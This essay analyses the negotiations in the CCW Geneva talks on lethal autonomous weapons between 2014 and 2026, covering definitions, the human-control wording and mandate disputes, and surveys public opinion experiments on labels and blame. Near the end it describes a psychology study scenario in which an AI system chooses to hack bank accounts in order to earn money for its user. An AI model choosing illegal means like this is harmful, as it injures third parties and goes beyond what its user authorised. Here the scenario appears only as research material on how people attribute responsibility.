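For a long time the Ottawa treaty was the best example of what a humanitarian campaign could achieve. According to *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a page by Cambodia's mine-clearance agency, CMAC, 164 states had agreed to the treaty by July 2024. The clinic reports that 94 of its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines since it came into force.

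Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the mine ban during the war, which the clinic calls unlawful. All six governments cited national security. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) also reports new threats that states would buy and spread cluster munitions.

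The harm that had justified the ban was still plain to see. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that at least 58 states and territories still have mines in the ground. These governments left because they had come to fear a Russian invasion more than they had in the 1990s, not because people had forgotten the victims or found a kinder description of the weapon. This supports the view that interests outweigh wording, at least for states on a dangerous border. Most parties have stayed, though, and the five that left did so openly and felt obliged to give reasons.

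Campaigners have begun to change their message in response. The clinic, which interviewed fourteen of them for its guide, accepts that humanitarian arguments alone may not persuade governments. It recommends explaining how a ban can serve national security, for example by keeping a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. The United States' change of mind about lasers suggests this can work, provided the enemy is likely to obey the ban.

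A state that left a treaty on autonomous weapons could start using them much sooner than a state that left the Ottawa treaty could lay mines. A state that has complied with the Ottawa treaty has destroyed its stocks, so it has to buy or make mines first. If a treaty only restricted how armies use their drones, the armies would keep the drones, and a government that withdrew might need only new software. That would make the rules less durable, but it might also make a nervous government more willing to accept them.

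## How the wording of the Geneva texts changed from 2014 to 2026

States have not yet written a treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2014 they have produced mandates, principles, reports and drafts, none of which is binding. Together, these texts record how governments with very different interests were willing to describe the weapons. The one who acts in a text may not be the one who has the duty, so it helps to identify both.

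### From cognition to functions

In 2016, the parties to the CCW set up the Group of Governmental Experts to discuss "emerging technologies in the area of LAWS", according to Digital Watch. The phrase refers to technologies related to a weapon, so a government could take part without admitting that the weapon existed. It doesn't mention any person, decision or duty.

Delegates in those years disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was. Some governments, including Britain's, took autonomy to mean something like thought or free will, while others used the word to mean only that a machine performs certain tasks alone. Five years later, the US Congressional Research Service (2021) still described both views, along with a third that saw no need for a definition.

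The Red Cross favoured looking at the tasks a weapon performs. The ICRC's *Expert Meeting* (2016) concentrates on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, and argues that experience with existing weapons can show where the limits on autonomy belong. An engineer can usually establish whether a missile picks its own target, which is easier to settle than whether a machine understands its orders. Focusing on tasks also made verbs that suggest agency less contentious, because a delegate could say that a weapon "selects" without implying that it thinks.

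The Group was still far from agreeing on a definition. In 2017 the United States told it that adopting one was "unnecessary."

### Principles without a definition

The first texts that everyone accepted assigned responsibility for the use of a weapon that had not been defined. The possible principles of 2018 and the eleven that the parties endorsed in 2019 both state that human responsibility for decisions on using weapons "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under this wording, people make the decisions and answer for them, but it does not specify which people or what they must do. The principle that the Group added in 2019 says that interaction between humans and machines should ensure lawful use, but leaves the form and timing of that interaction open.

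The Group's 2023 report was more practical. It said that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train its operators. That November the parties asked the Group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Supporters of a treaty could read this as a step towards one, while opponents could take it to mean that a declaration would be enough.

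### The rolling text

In 2024 the Group's new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested that delegations work on a single draft. He later told a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, that this had moved them away from "political positioning" and towards technical questions. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) reproduces the July 2024 draft, which described a weapon that can "select and engage a target" on its own once somebody has activated it. By 18 December 2025 the draft described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target with no operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks".

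In the earlier version, a person activates the weapon and then does nothing more. The later version leaves out the activation and describes only what the machine does. A separate sentence adds that a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. The later version also adds the word "identify", which may narrow the definition slightly, since a weapon now has to do three things alone instead of two. Negotiators tried other wordings too. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) quotes a version from the Chair that refers to the absence of intervention by "a human operating the system".

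The duties in the December text all fall on people. Humanitarian law, according to the GGE on LAWS, "imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". The central requirement is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use of the weapons lawful. States should provide it by the following means, among others:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
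- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- safeguards that stop the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including by learning in real time;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

This wording sets out the control frame in some detail and follows the Red Cross proposals fairly closely, though it uses "should" instead of imposing a firm duty. Governments can evidently deny that machines have any legal duty and still worry that a machine will rewrite its mission. Campaigners also accepted the denial. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the March session, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the sentence that accountability cannot pass to machines.

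### What the Group cut in September 2026

At the March session, Belgium warned other delegations against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to the women's peace organisation WILPF. When the Group met for the last time, on 31 August, the latest draft contained prohibitions, regulations and a good deal about the human role. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to adopt the draft "in either its current form or a stronger one".

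On 3 September the Chair presented a revision that left out a paragraph on what Austria called "manufacturing and other issues". In the December version, that paragraph said that states "shall refrain from" manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair explained that he removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would dilute duties that states already had.

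The Chair also changed what commanders have to know. Under the December text, states were to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. He said understanding is difficult to ensure, so under the new version it only had to be possible. An army could in principle meet that standard by issuing a good manual, even if nobody read it.

On the last day of the talks, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising the document after the cameras went off and observers had to leave, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing *The Washington Post*. The two delegations had a provision removed that would have required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. All 128 parties accepted the result that night, according to Italy's mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The table draws on the transcripts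 and the list of cuts in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A weapon that "can" identify, select and engage a target alone | A weapon that "is capable of" doing so, whatever its purpose |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", in the words of several speakers |
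| Law that the human role serves | International law, "in particular" humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| Making and trading unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Paragraph deleted |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References deleted |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference deleted |
| Knowledge of the weapon | States ensure that people understand it | States ensure that people can understand it |
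| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not mentioned | In a later draft, then deleted |
| Legal reviews of new weapons | States "should" carry them out | States "must", as far as their existing obligations go |

Campaigners say that Russia and the United States weakened the text, and on most of these points the two countries did. The exception is predictability and the three qualities listed with it. These words were not in the December text, but were added in a later draft and then removed. Their removal makes the September elements weaker than the summer draft but no weaker than the December text.

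The wording on legal reviews, by contrast, became stronger. In January, Human Rights Watch had complained that the rolling text listed reviews among things states should do "in addition to their legal obligations", although many states are already obliged to carry them out. The September text used "must" instead. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, immediately stated for the record that the word only reflected each state's existing obligations. The change therefore adds no obligations for Turkey or the United States, but the text no longer implies to other states that reviews are optional.

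France told the preparatory meeting a week later that some subjects were still missing, including the review of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The December text had covered both. On the afternoon of 4 September, Turkey was still explaining how it read a paragraph on mission parameters, so negotiators probably dropped or cut down that safeguard in the last few hours.

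### A definition based on capability

The definition was weakened less during the final week. Another United Nations transcript shows that, before the Group adopted it, the Chair stated for the record that states should read it as depending on what a system can do, regardless of its design purpose or primary function. The Group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. Such a definition would have resembled the 1995 laser protocol, which prohibits only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. A government could then have exempted a drone by saying that its engineers had built it for reconnaissance.

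The Chair also explained the difference between a particular group of targets and a category. If a crew identifies four tanks at a crossroads and fires a weapon that attacks those four, the weapon appears to fall outside the definition on his reading, because people have determined the group. If the crew instead sends the weapon to attack tanks in general, and "the system itself determines" which ones, the definition covers it. The definition would also cover Harpy, which looks for any radar of the right kind.

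This is agent language in the most technical passage of the negotiation, and it would be hard to remove. These weapons differ from others because a machine picks the individual target, so a definition has to mention the picking. The United States, which rejects the idea of a machine as a moral agent, told the preparatory meeting that this definition clearly describes "what about [LAWS] is distinctive". By 2026, then, the United States could accept a text that described the machine as acting, as long as the text did not assign it duties.

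### How delegations described the weapon and the people

The American delegation had been less relaxed about the words for people. The Lieber Institute reported that the delegation rejected "human control" in March 2026. Another delegation defended the phrase during the final session, arguing in a United Nations transcript that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon violates the law.

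The outcome seems to be a compromise in word order. Turkey spoke of "control and human judgment" just before adoption, and the Chair and the United States did so afterwards. In that order, "human" clearly describes the judgement but only arguably the control, which might include an automatic cut-off or a geographical limit in the software. Other governments did not draw this distinction. France said that the report reaffirms human control over these systems, and Italy said that people exercise it "directly or indirectly". Turkey added that the phrase does not require constant direct control.

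At the preparatory meeting in September, none of the first thirteen delegations to discuss autonomous weapons described the weapons as deciding anything. Six of them (Russia, Austria, Panama, France, Italy and the United States) mentioned human control or judgement. The other seven, including China, India and the United Kingdom, spoke mainly about procedure and the future of the talks.

Both supporters and opponents of a treaty spoke of human control. Austria said that humans "must always remain in control" and asked for negotiations on a protocol. Russia called human control important but opposed any new restrictions. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes China's "rhetorical commitment to human control" as leaving ample room for interpretation. A government's position on the mandate would have been a better guide to its vote than its description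 of the machine.

Agent language was more common outside the negotiations. Reuters and the Associated Press used "killer robots" in their reports on the November conference, and the Associated Press described one proposal as limiting "the ability of machines to kill". Campaigners also kept the name, but they spent most of 2026 asking governments to preserve particular paragraphs on control, predictability and design, in language familiar to any military lawyer.

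### The November conference

The adopted report asked the Seventh Review Conference to endorse the elements and to decide by consensus what the Group should do next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. That was no longer possible, so the question was whether states would at least agree to negotiate one.

On 22 October, fifty states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, called for a strict negotiating mandate. This Irish-led group proposed 25 days of talks over three sessions in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays *The Guardian*. The United Kingdom did not join the group. A proposal that allowed until 2028 had wider appeal. ABC News reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand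 and Panama also proposed launching negotiations.

Russia's first objection concerned the observers. At the preparatory meeting it had argued that the rules of procedure give non-governmental groups no automatic right to speak in plenary sessions. According to a United Nations transcript, it confirmed the rules for those three days only, on condition that such groups keep to their speciality and make no accusations against states, and said this set no precedent. The dispute over observers' rights resumed on Monday 16 November and disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

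The most detailed account of what followed is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and he makes no secret of his disappointment, but the sequence of drafts he gives agrees with the shorter reports by the news agencies. A clear majority supported the 2028 proposal early in the week. Then the mandate changed as follows:

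| Time | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
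| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Hardly anyone knew what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations. Supporters of a treaty dropped their demand for a protocol and then their demand that the instrument be binding, but Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Both terms had been removed from the text by the time the conference ended, after four in the morning.

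The Group now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate its instrument, and the parties will have to decide later, again by consensus, whether it is legally binding. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Farge that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That view has some merit, because "elaborate" is weaker than "negotiate" only if states treat it that way. The UN committee that wrote the 2024 cybercrime convention, which Russia had first proposed, also had a mandate to "elaborate" it. But that committee could vote, and its mandate called for a convention. The Geneva mandate doesn't specify what kind of instrument the Group should produce, and any single delegation can block it.

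Negotiators fought that night over what states would do, what they would call the result, and whether it would contain prohibitions. None of the disputed words described the weapon. The parties had settled its definition eleven weeks earlier, and nobody is reported to have reopened it. If a disagreement about agents and tools had been the main obstacle, agreement on a definition should have made the mandate easier to reach. It may have helped a little, since the conference did produce a mandate. But the states that opposed binding rules before the definition existed still opposed them afterwards.

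### Counting the supporters

Support for regulation is hard to track over these years because the published totals measure different things. The Star's *Human Rights Watch eyes treaty banning ‘killer robots’* (2020) reported that 30 of the 97 states with a known position favoured a ban. The civil society alliance CIVICUS reported the General Assembly's vote of December 2024, and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reported the committee vote of November 2025. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* covers the joint statement of September 2025, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) gives the count for August 2026.

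| Date | States in favour | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 30 | A ban on fully autonomous weapons |
| December 2024 | 166 (3 against, 15 abstaining) | An Assembly resolution that set up informal consultations |
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations based on the rolling text |
| November 2025 | 156 (5 against, 8 abstaining) | A committee resolution on finishing the elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
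| December 2025 | 164 (6 against) | A resolution to the same effect, in the full Assembly |
| August 2026 | More than 70, including 66 CCW parties | Negotiations based on the Group's text |
| September 2026 | 76, including 70 CCW parties | Moving to negotiations |
| October 2026 | 50 | A strict negotiating mandate |
| October 2026 | 163 | A further UN resolution |
| November 2026 | About 100 | Legally binding rules within a short time |

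Stop Killer Robots' count of 130 states, also from 2026, is higher than most of these because its criterion is the least specific. It includes states that want a binding instrument of some kind, whether or not they belong to the CCW or accept a particular text or date.

The UN votes hardly changed between 2024 and 2026. The resolutions make only modest demands, and Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the 2025 resolution did not call for negotiations. But the number of states ready to negotiate rose from 42 to 76 in a year. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. In most forums, that would have been enough to open negotiations, though not necessarily to finish them.

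Comparing 2020 with 2026 is riskier because both the demand and the support for it changed. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service listed France and Germany among the opponents of a pre-emptive ban. In 2025 both joined the statement that the rolling text was ready for negotiation, as did twelve other NATO members. France and Germany still had not accepted the ban, but the new proposal would prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest, which a government that intends to keep autonomous air defences can support.

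This is some of the better evidence that wording helped, because two significant military powers rejected one wording and later accepted another. The evidence would be stronger if either had cited the description of the weapon as its reason. The new wording also committed them to less, and they risked little by supporting negotiations while Russia could be relied on to block them.

The number of supporters also grew as the text got weaker. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties in August, before the cuts, and 70 in September. These states evidently wanted negotiations to start and did not insist on the strongest available draft. Human Rights Watch had said on 1 September that anything less than the draft would undo the progress made, but after the cuts it too accepted less, calling the adopted text a "sufficient foundation" for negotiations.

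### Whether war changed the wording

While diplomats revised these sentences, armies were using more autonomy in the field. Reuters mentions growing alarm over autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), describes Ukraine and Gaza as testing grounds that help make automated warfare seem normal. Events like these might be enough to explain the changes in the Geneva texts, even if the choice of frame had no effect.

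The functional definition predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine by years. The American directive of 2012 already used it, and the Red Cross was urging governments to adopt it in 2016. The war may well explain why other governments stopped resisting it. In 2016 France could say that autonomous weapons did not exist, and nobody could show it one that met its definition. That was much harder to say in 2024, when drones were attacking on their own at least occasionally. Britain dropped its demanding definition in June 2022, four months after the invasion, although peers and campaigners had been criticising it since 2018.

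The war could explain the growth in support at least as well as the wording could. The deadlines could also explain it, since the Group's mandate and the Secretary-General's deadline both ran out in 2026, and governments often state their positions shortly before a decision. The counts alone are not enough to separate these causes.

War also made the opponents of regulation more determined. FIIA attributes the great powers' reluctance to geopolitical rivalry and the pursuit of military advantage, and Russia was fighting a war in which both sides depended on drones. But fourteen NATO members said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate rules on weapons their armies were still learning to use, even though fear of Russia had led several states near the fighting to leave the mine ban. This suggests that battlefield use was not the only influence on states' positions.

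## Whether labels change public support for a ban

Between 2014 and 2026, governments faced new wording, new wars and new deadlines at about the same time, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of the wording from governments' positions alone. A survey experiment can measure that effect, at least on ordinary people, by asking two randomly chosen groups the same question with one phrase changed. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the phrase.

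Campaigners who rely on the Martens clause can also use such surveys to support their legal case. The surveys would help much less if people disliked the weapons only because of a frightening name.

### "Killer robots" and "autonomous weapons"

Charli Carpenter, who also interviewed the campaigners for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, tested the name in 2013, soon after the campaign's launch. She placed two questions in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. One explained that several nations were developing robotic weapons that "can independently make targeting and firing decisions" and asked how people felt about the trend towards using them in war. The other asked whether they supported a campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to kill. Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, reproduce the two versions:

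| Question | Half the sample read | The other half read |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war | "robotic weapons" | "lethal robots" |
| The campaign | an unnamed campaign against "fully autonomous weapons" | the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" |

Duck of Minerva's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013) found that the name used for the weapons made almost no difference to public opinion, and any difference was within the survey's margin of error. Overall, 55 percent of respondents opposed the weapons, 26 percent favoured them and 18 percent were unsure. Nearly 40 percent of all respondents were strongly opposed, and 53 percent supported the campaign to ban them. In openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*, Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear that people already had.

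This is good evidence against the charge of scaremongering. It is equally good evidence that the name didn't win people over, though Carpenter wrote on Duck of Minerva that campaigners had always meant it more for the media. She could still have missed a small effect, because with 500 people in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points. The name might also have alarmed some people and seemed silly to others, leaving average support unchanged.

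A more serious limit is that both groups read the same explanation, in which the weapons make decisions independently. Carpenter meant "lethal robots" to suggest soldiers and "robotic weapons" to suggest equipment, but people read this explanation before they saw either phrase. Her experiment therefore compared a lurid name with a dry one for weapons already described as agents. To test the framing itself, she would have needed to give half the sample a description of the weapons as tools, for instance that commanders launch weapons that strike whatever matches a target profile.

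In explaining their views, opponents of the weapons most often wrote that machines cannot match human judgement of a situation, and many mentioned accountability, empathy or malfunction. Supporters most often wanted to protect American troops. Yet opposition was highest among active-duty troops, though a sample of 1,000 cannot have included many of them. Carpenter had coded only about half of the written answers when she reported these reasons, and her survey covered only one country.

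### Films about killer robots

Kevin Young and Carpenter published a fuller study in 2018, which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and television series they had seen from a list that included several about murderous machines. Half answered this before the questions on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first group had science fiction fresh in mind when asked about the weapons.

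Neither asking about science fiction films first nor using the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first. The order of the questions was random, but people choose which films they watch, and those who watch a lot of science fiction may differ in other ways that affect their views on weapons. Young and Carpenter describe the earlier work on the label as an "exploratory analysis" and may have reused its respondents, in which case the two findings about the label are not independent.

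If they are right, the Terminator pictures that accompany so many news reports have little effect on most readers' opinion of the weapons. Rosert and Sauer's complaint that such pictures make the weapons seem unreal could still hold, because somebody can firmly oppose killer robots and also believe they are fifty years away. Neither survey included a question about how far off respondents thought the weapons were.

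### What Carpenter and Horowitz disagreed about

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, suspected that the opposition Carpenter had found depended on how little information her question included. In an experiment published in 2016, he asked people a similar question, whether the United States should develop the weapons. Among those given no other information, 48 percent were opposed, 38 percent were in favour and 15 percent were unsure. Other groups also read whether the military would use the weapons to defend American ships and bases or to attack, and whether the weapons would be more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience.

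Carpenter objected on Duck of Minerva that he had asked leading questions and that all his scenarios favoured the weapons. None included dead civilians or a machine out of control. She also thought he had measured the point at which people set aside their moral views for practical reasons when an expert invites them to, rather than conscience itself. She pointed out that a majority of Americans still opposed torture even when pollsters described cases in which it would work.

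In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience, but had shown that opinion depends on context. He argued that most people know little about such weapons, so they form their views as they hear politicians and campaigners argue, and an experiment can imitate those arguments. He had left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already found that people disliked them. He added that asking the question without context also introduces bias, since a pacifist will oppose an autonomous weapon simply because it is a weapon.

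Horowitz's scenarios could show that opposition shrinks under favourable assumptions, but not how far it would grow under unfavourable ones, and his convenience sample may not resemble the American public. But Carpenter's distinction between moral and practical reasons is hard to maintain, because someone who wants to save soldiers' lives surely has a moral reason too. Her survey is the better guide to what people think before they hear any arguments, while his better indicates how that opinion would change in a real dispute over a treaty, when defence ministries would certainly say that the weapons protect troops.

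Carpenter changed what the weapons were called and found no effect on public opinion. Horowitz found a considerable effect, but from changing what people believed the weapons would achieve, so the two results do not conflict on labels.

Jason Millar and AJung Moon, who study the ethics of robots, side mostly with Carpenter. They ask readers to imagine a poll on whether the government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People could answer without knowing what a phased cyclotron is, because they have opinions about terrorism. They think questions about protecting troops have the same defect. Such questions may also make people feel sympathy for the machine by presenting it as a guardian. In one experiment they cite, people hesitated longer before crushing a small robot with a mallet if they had heard a story in which it had a name and liked to play.

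They extend this warning to wording that presents robots as "ethical agents or decision-makers". By that standard, Carpenter's question should have worried them, because it tells every respondent that the weapons make targeting and firing decisions, yet they find no obvious bias in it. They admit that nobody had yet established how much such wording distorts polls about weapons.

### Accidents matter more than dignity

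*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) tested three of the campaign's main arguments on 999 American adults. Participants read about the commander of a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram in Nigeria, who has learned of a suspected training camp in a village. He can send a drone whose pilot decides what to hit, or one in which a computer program decides. Participants chose between the two drones after reading about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, and the information on that risk differed between participants.

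Only 7 percent of people chose the autonomous drone when they had no information about risk. The odds of choosing it doubled when people read that both drones carried the same risk, which implies support of roughly 13 percent. The odds rose another tenfold, implying roughly 60 percent support, when people read that the piloted drone was modestly more likely to hit the wrong people. Support rose little further when the piloted drone was described as much riskier, so a sizeable minority still preferred a human pilot who would probably kill more civilians.

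The first of these increases suggests that many people assume the autonomous drone is less accurate. A separate group of 300 Americans confirmed this, estimating the risk of misidentification at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one.

Other arguments had less effect. Some participants read that officers in the chain of command would be held responsible for any unlawful killing of civilians, but this did not make them more willing to choose the autonomous drone. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, most people agreed that it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred.

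A month later, the researchers asked 836 of the original participants about dignity. Those who cared more about it were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But some of this correlation was built in, because one of the three statements used to measure their concern, "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", nearly repeats the question about the drone. Accuracy also outweighed this concern when the autonomous drone was the more accurate one. In the larger survey, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one drone or the other, although 41 percent thought that being killed by a computer program was less ethical.

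These findings raise a problem for Rosert and Sauer's advice to put dignity first. Better software cannot answer the dignity argument, but the American public seems to be moved mainly by accuracy. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka recommend combining both arguments. They also predict that the public will support autonomous weapons if these prove more reliable than people. That prediction goes beyond their evidence, because participants had to accept the stated risks as true, whereas in a real debate each side would dispute the other's figures. Participants also chose between two drones for a strike, which is different from deciding whether to oppose a treaty. Someone could prefer the more accurate drone for the strike in Nigeria and still want rules on where armies may use it.

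*Mind over Metal*, a 2026 study by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, extended this work to cover Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. It varied the risk of error and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and that the type of enemy made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries. The sensitivity to accidents is therefore not limited to Americans and does not depend on asking about terrorists.

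Some weapons seem to repel people regardless of their effects. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) describes an experiment on Americans that randomly varied the type of weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the effectiveness of a strike. Civilian deaths mattered most, but people also relied heavily on the type of weapon. If a campaign led people to see autonomous weapons as repellent in themselves, opposition might depend less on how accurate the weapons are. The surveys about drones suggest that this has not happened yet.

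### Menacing pictures and general fear of AI

Campaigns use pictures as well as names. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested the effects of pictures and written statements on a representative sample of 1,936 American adults. Some participants read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, others read that it could "spell the end of humanity", and the rest read both statements or neither. Participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or film villains such as the Terminator, or no picture. They then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it altogether.

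On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful text and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one. Neither differed significantly from the 2.50 average among people who read neither. The pictures had no clear effect alone but seemed to reinforce a matching text. Across the sixteen combinations, support ranged from 2.70 among people who read the hopeful text beside Siri and Alexa to 2.22 among those who read the frightening text beside the film villains, a difference of about half a point after reading one sentence once. Years of news coverage might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it.

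The experiment was about AI in general and used frames of hope and danger. It did not compare describing AI as an agent with describing it as a tool, because every participant first read a definition that mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves".

Fear of AI may not turn people against its military use. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last of these had the least support in every country. But people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI overall, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that some people think their own country should have dangerous technology. A Gallup poll found a similar pattern. *Many oppose AI weapons — until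 China builds them* (Axios, 2025) reports that Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons by 48 percent to 39, but that opinions changed once they believed another country was working on them.

Belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support in the nine countries, followed by hawkish views on military force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy mattered mainly for the fully autonomous system. Jungherr and colleagues did not vary the wording, so these are correlations, but they suggest that the worry behind the phrase "killer robots" is narrower than the phrase's prominence implies.

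### Who gets the blame

The United States objects to agent language partly because it might let people shift responsibility to a machine. Psychologists have tested whether it does, though not with weapons.

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) told 122 American students about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose dangerous advice on treating a cold had killed one person and put others in hospital. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice and "made an error". In the instrument version, the company had designed it to give good advice, and a dangerous recommendation "was generated". The students then rated how responsible the program, the company and the patients were, on a scale from 1 to 100.

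The program's average rating was almost the same in the agent version (50) as in the other (49). Because the ratings were unevenly spread, the researchers used a statistical model that also accounted for experience with AI. The results indicated that agent wording increased the program's share of responsibility among students with little experience and reduced the company's share among students overall. The second result needs caution because the company's average rating was slightly higher in the agent version (72 against 69). The versions also differed in content as well as grammar, since only one called the advice an error.

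An earlier experiment found a clearer shift. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described an image-making program to online workers as either an artist's tool or an artist in its own right. Workers who read the agent description assigned more responsibility to the program and to the technologist who had built it, and less to the human artist who used it. If this carried over to weapons, calling a drone an agent would lead people to hold the officer who launched it less responsible and the company that sold it more responsible. However, the students' judgements of Health A.I., the company behind the medical program, went in the opposite direction, so it is too early to rely on either pattern.

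Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their two descriptions differed in what the program did as well as in the words for it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied the facts on purpose. About 160 British and American participants read about an AI system that made money by hacking bank accounts, and rated the blame due to the system and its user from 0 to 100:

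| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

Participants shifted blame to the AI once it chose the means, and giving it a goal of its own did not shift blame further. In another experiment, participants also judged the developer to be an important cause, which reduced the causal role they assigned to the user but not to the AI.

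An autonomous weapon resembles the middle case, because a commander sets the aim and the software picks the target. People might therefore partly blame the machine for a bad strike even if a report used neutral verbs. Removing "decides" from a treaty would not change the fact that prompts this reaction, which is that the software picks the target. But the comparison is loose, since the user who asked for money had no reason to expect a crime, while a commander who launches a weapon expects it to kill.

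None of the experiments on blame measured views on regulation. A person who blames the machine might want to ban it, or might see less need for rules on the people who build and use it.

### From respondents to delegations

An experiment closer to the dispute in Geneva is under way. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) describes a survey of Americans and Israelis that varies whether an operator or a machine has authority over a drone strike, and whether words or pictures present the target as less than human. Lushenko had no results to report in November 2025. Even this survey changes who controls the strike, so it will not isolate the effect of describing the same weapon in two ways.

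None of these experiments sampled negotiators, either. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka warn that political elites and soldiers may think differently from the public. Delegates have spent years on definitions and know what the weapons do, so a label gives them little new information. They also act on instructions, so they may vote against a description they privately find persuasive, or accept one they find absurd as part of a bargain.

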